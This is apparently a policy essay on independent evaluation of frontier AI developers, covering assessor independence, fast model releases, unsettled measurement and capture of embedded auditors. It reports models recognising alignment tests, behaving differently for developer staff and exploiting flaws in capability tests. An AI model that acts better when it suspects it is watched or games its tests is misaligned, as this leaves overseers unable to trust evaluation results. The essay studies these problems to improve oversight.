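The study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that similar formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI developers respond more consistently. Stephen Casper, one of its four authors, has also argued for embedded evaluators. The recommendation leaves room for judgement through words like "significant" and "proportionate". It is still sensible, because a duty to respond would create a record, so evaluators would not have to guess whether developers had fixed problems without saying so.

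Kalkar and colleagues describe how this could work for licensed verifiers. The company would document what it did about each finding and why, and send this to the verifier and the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would then retest the fix where people use the system and check that it had not broken anything else. The oversight body would receive the full findings, including confidential ones, and evaluators would share anonymous lessons about recurring failures. Keeping a list of open findings lets supervisors know how many remain, but does not guarantee that anyone closes them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew it had 31 open findings when it failed.

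### Six possible clients

AI assessors have very few potential clients. Six companies signed the White House accord. If an assessor earned the same amount from all six, each would supply 17% of its income, already above the usual 10% or 15% threshold, and losing any one would be expensive.

An assessor that takes no fees still depends on developers for access. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's evaluations of individual models and marks those done in partnership with developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. If either company ended the partnership, METR would lose a large part of what it exists to study.

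This is a good reason to have someone other than the developer assign and pay outside assessors, and to give those assessors a legal right of access. It does not justify less outside assessment, because a developer's own assessors answer only to the developer. Having more clients would not fully solve the problem either, since Arthur Andersen failed as Enron's auditor even though Enron supplied well under 1% of its income.

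The one big advantage of a small market is that a government could afford to examine every company in it. A moderately well-funded agency could put a resident team in each leading AI developer, which Gujarat's regulator could never have done in each factory.

### Models that change within months

The FDA can take ten months to review a drug because the molecule doesn't change during the review. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, had a more capable model by September and launched another in November. A ten-month review that began in July would have finished the following May, after OpenAI had developed at least two newer models.

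Some inspection systems that predate AI also deal with products that keep changing. Charnock and colleagues list American and British laws and rules that put inspectors on site in nuclear power, banking, food hygiene and meat production. Meat is perhaps the most useful comparison. American law has government inspectors examine animals before slaughter, because inspecting last week's cattle would reveal very little about this week's.

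Fast change strengthens the case for continuous assessment and for assessing practices that outlast a single model, such as how a developer monitors its AI agents, who can override a safeguard and how the company decides to release a model. However, an assessor may approve a procedure that the company ignores, as PIP's certifier did. Charnock and colleagues include unannounced assessment among their options but not among their main recommendations. A resident team would be well placed to do it, since it could check what the agents are doing on any ordinary day.

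### Nothing to measure twice

AI has no equivalent of Gujarat's chimney readings for the risks that worry people most. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) fears that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

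Even capability, which is easier to test than alignment, depends heavily on the method. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives two striking examples:

- The British institute let models use 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) instead of 10 million in a hacking test. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit.
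- METR estimated the length of task that GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by how long a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. After people reviewed the results and removed successes that the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the test, it fell to about 6.

Two honest assessors could therefore publish figures that differ by a factor of two. A developer can use this difference to dismiss a result it dislikes, so it matters who decides which method is right. OpenAI asks assessors of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its coding agent. This request is reasonable because testing a model with poor tools makes it look safer than it is, but it gives the developer some influence over the method.

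Secret tests might stop developers from training models to pass them. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) explored this idea in a simulation with six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 simulated months, the developers gradually learned which skills each test rewarded and invested accordingly. When the evaluator kept its tests private, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most tests but less closely on a few, depending on which skills the private versions rewarded.

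The simulation by Dave and colleagues suggests that keeping a test secret does not make up for testing the wrong thing. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not a prediction, and their result partly follows from how they defined satisfaction. They did not vary who pays the evaluator, so the simulation has no bearing on the client-pays model.

The lack of an agreed measure is a reason to issue fewer certificates that protect developers in court, because a certificate implies a standard that does not exist yet. The lack of a measure is also a reason to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other people can disagree with the assessor's judgement. Many smaller facts are still easy to double-check, such as whether a monitoring system was switched on last month or whether a developer ran the tests it described.

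### Models that recognise a test

Factory operators can clean up before an announced inspection, but an AI model may itself recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a test in which high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered correctly. But according to OpenAI, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of samples, compared with none in the versions without that threat. Its correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how it would behave when it did not suspect a test.

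In August 2026 Transluce found that models also adjust their behaviour to who the user appears to be. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. The average effect was small, but models gave more cautious answers and reasoned for longer when the user appeared to work for an AI developer. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer models no longer do this. Transluce's Jacob Steinhardt said the field does not know how to solve the problem.

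If models behave better than usual with a developer's own staff, self-assessment has the same weakness, possibly in a worse form. This is a reason for more outside assessment, and particularly for letting assessors see what models do in ordinary use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants to sample models' behaviour when they do not detect that they are being observed. Steinhardt replies that sampling real conversations cannot reveal problems that have not happened yet. Assessors probably need to sample real conversations as well as run tests, and to treat a test that finds no problems as weak evidence when the model may have detected the test.

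### Experts who change sides

Chiodo thinks an audit team should include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because people cannot audit work they do not understand. He also thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files are as useless to them as none. Meeting both demands brings assessors closer to developers, because assessors have to recruit developers' former employees and spend time with current ones.

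Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding assessors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" (quoted in Krywko). Chiodo makes the same point about auditors who go for drinks with the staff on Friday nights. The New York Fed also had a problem with cultural capture, so changing how AI assessors are paid would not remove it.

Waiting periods are less useful in AI than in banking. Banking rules change little during a senior examiner's one-year wait, but an AI expert who spends a year away from advanced models returns with outdated knowledge. A shorter wait would keep experts' knowledge more current but do less to stop them from thinking about their next job.

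Assessments might be more effective if one group produced the evidence and another judged it. *notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* argues that the two tasks probably require different skills, and calls it strange that papers on AI auditing so often combine them. The people who try to break into a developer's systems do not have to work for the organisation that makes the overall assessment. This would fit well with Brundage and colleagues' suggestion to limit recent employees to narrow technical tasks. The post also predicts that the company will supply most of the facts, which would be risky without spot checks, as the fabricated rat studies at Industrial Bio-Test showed.

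### Who should have to prove what

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI think outside evaluation puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. Leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree widely about how likely this is. The campaigners argue that developers should therefore have to show that their research is safe before continuing it. Outside evaluation instead lets a developer continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous, even though tests cannot establish that a model is safe. The campaigners also believe that evaluation has drawn money and talented people away from efforts to pass laws.

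The Belfer Center's figures give this objection some support. If only one of 211 worrying findings led to binding action, evaluation without legal force is a weak restraint.

Defenders of evaluation reply that a law placing the burden of proof on companies still needs people who can judge the evidence. The American law that made drug companies prove their products work followed decades of weaker rules and a public outcry, and it would have had little effect without reviewers who could read the trials. Evaluators can also show legislators that a requirement is practical. Placing the burden of proof on companies is also not enough by itself. REACH does this for chemicals, and most of the files that officials examine still have gaps.

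The reply is mostly right, but it leaves open what should happen when the evidence is inconclusive. Under a rule like the one for drugs, METR's doubts about Anthropic's "very low" risk rating could have kept a model off the market.

The objection is therefore mainly about the law, although evaluators who rely on developers' goodwill are in a weak position to campaign for a stricter one. A strict burden of proof would also be much harder to meet for AI than for drugs, because nobody has a settled method for proving that a very capable model is safe. For now, such a rule would amount to a pause. The campaigners want a pause anyway, but most developers would fight such a law.
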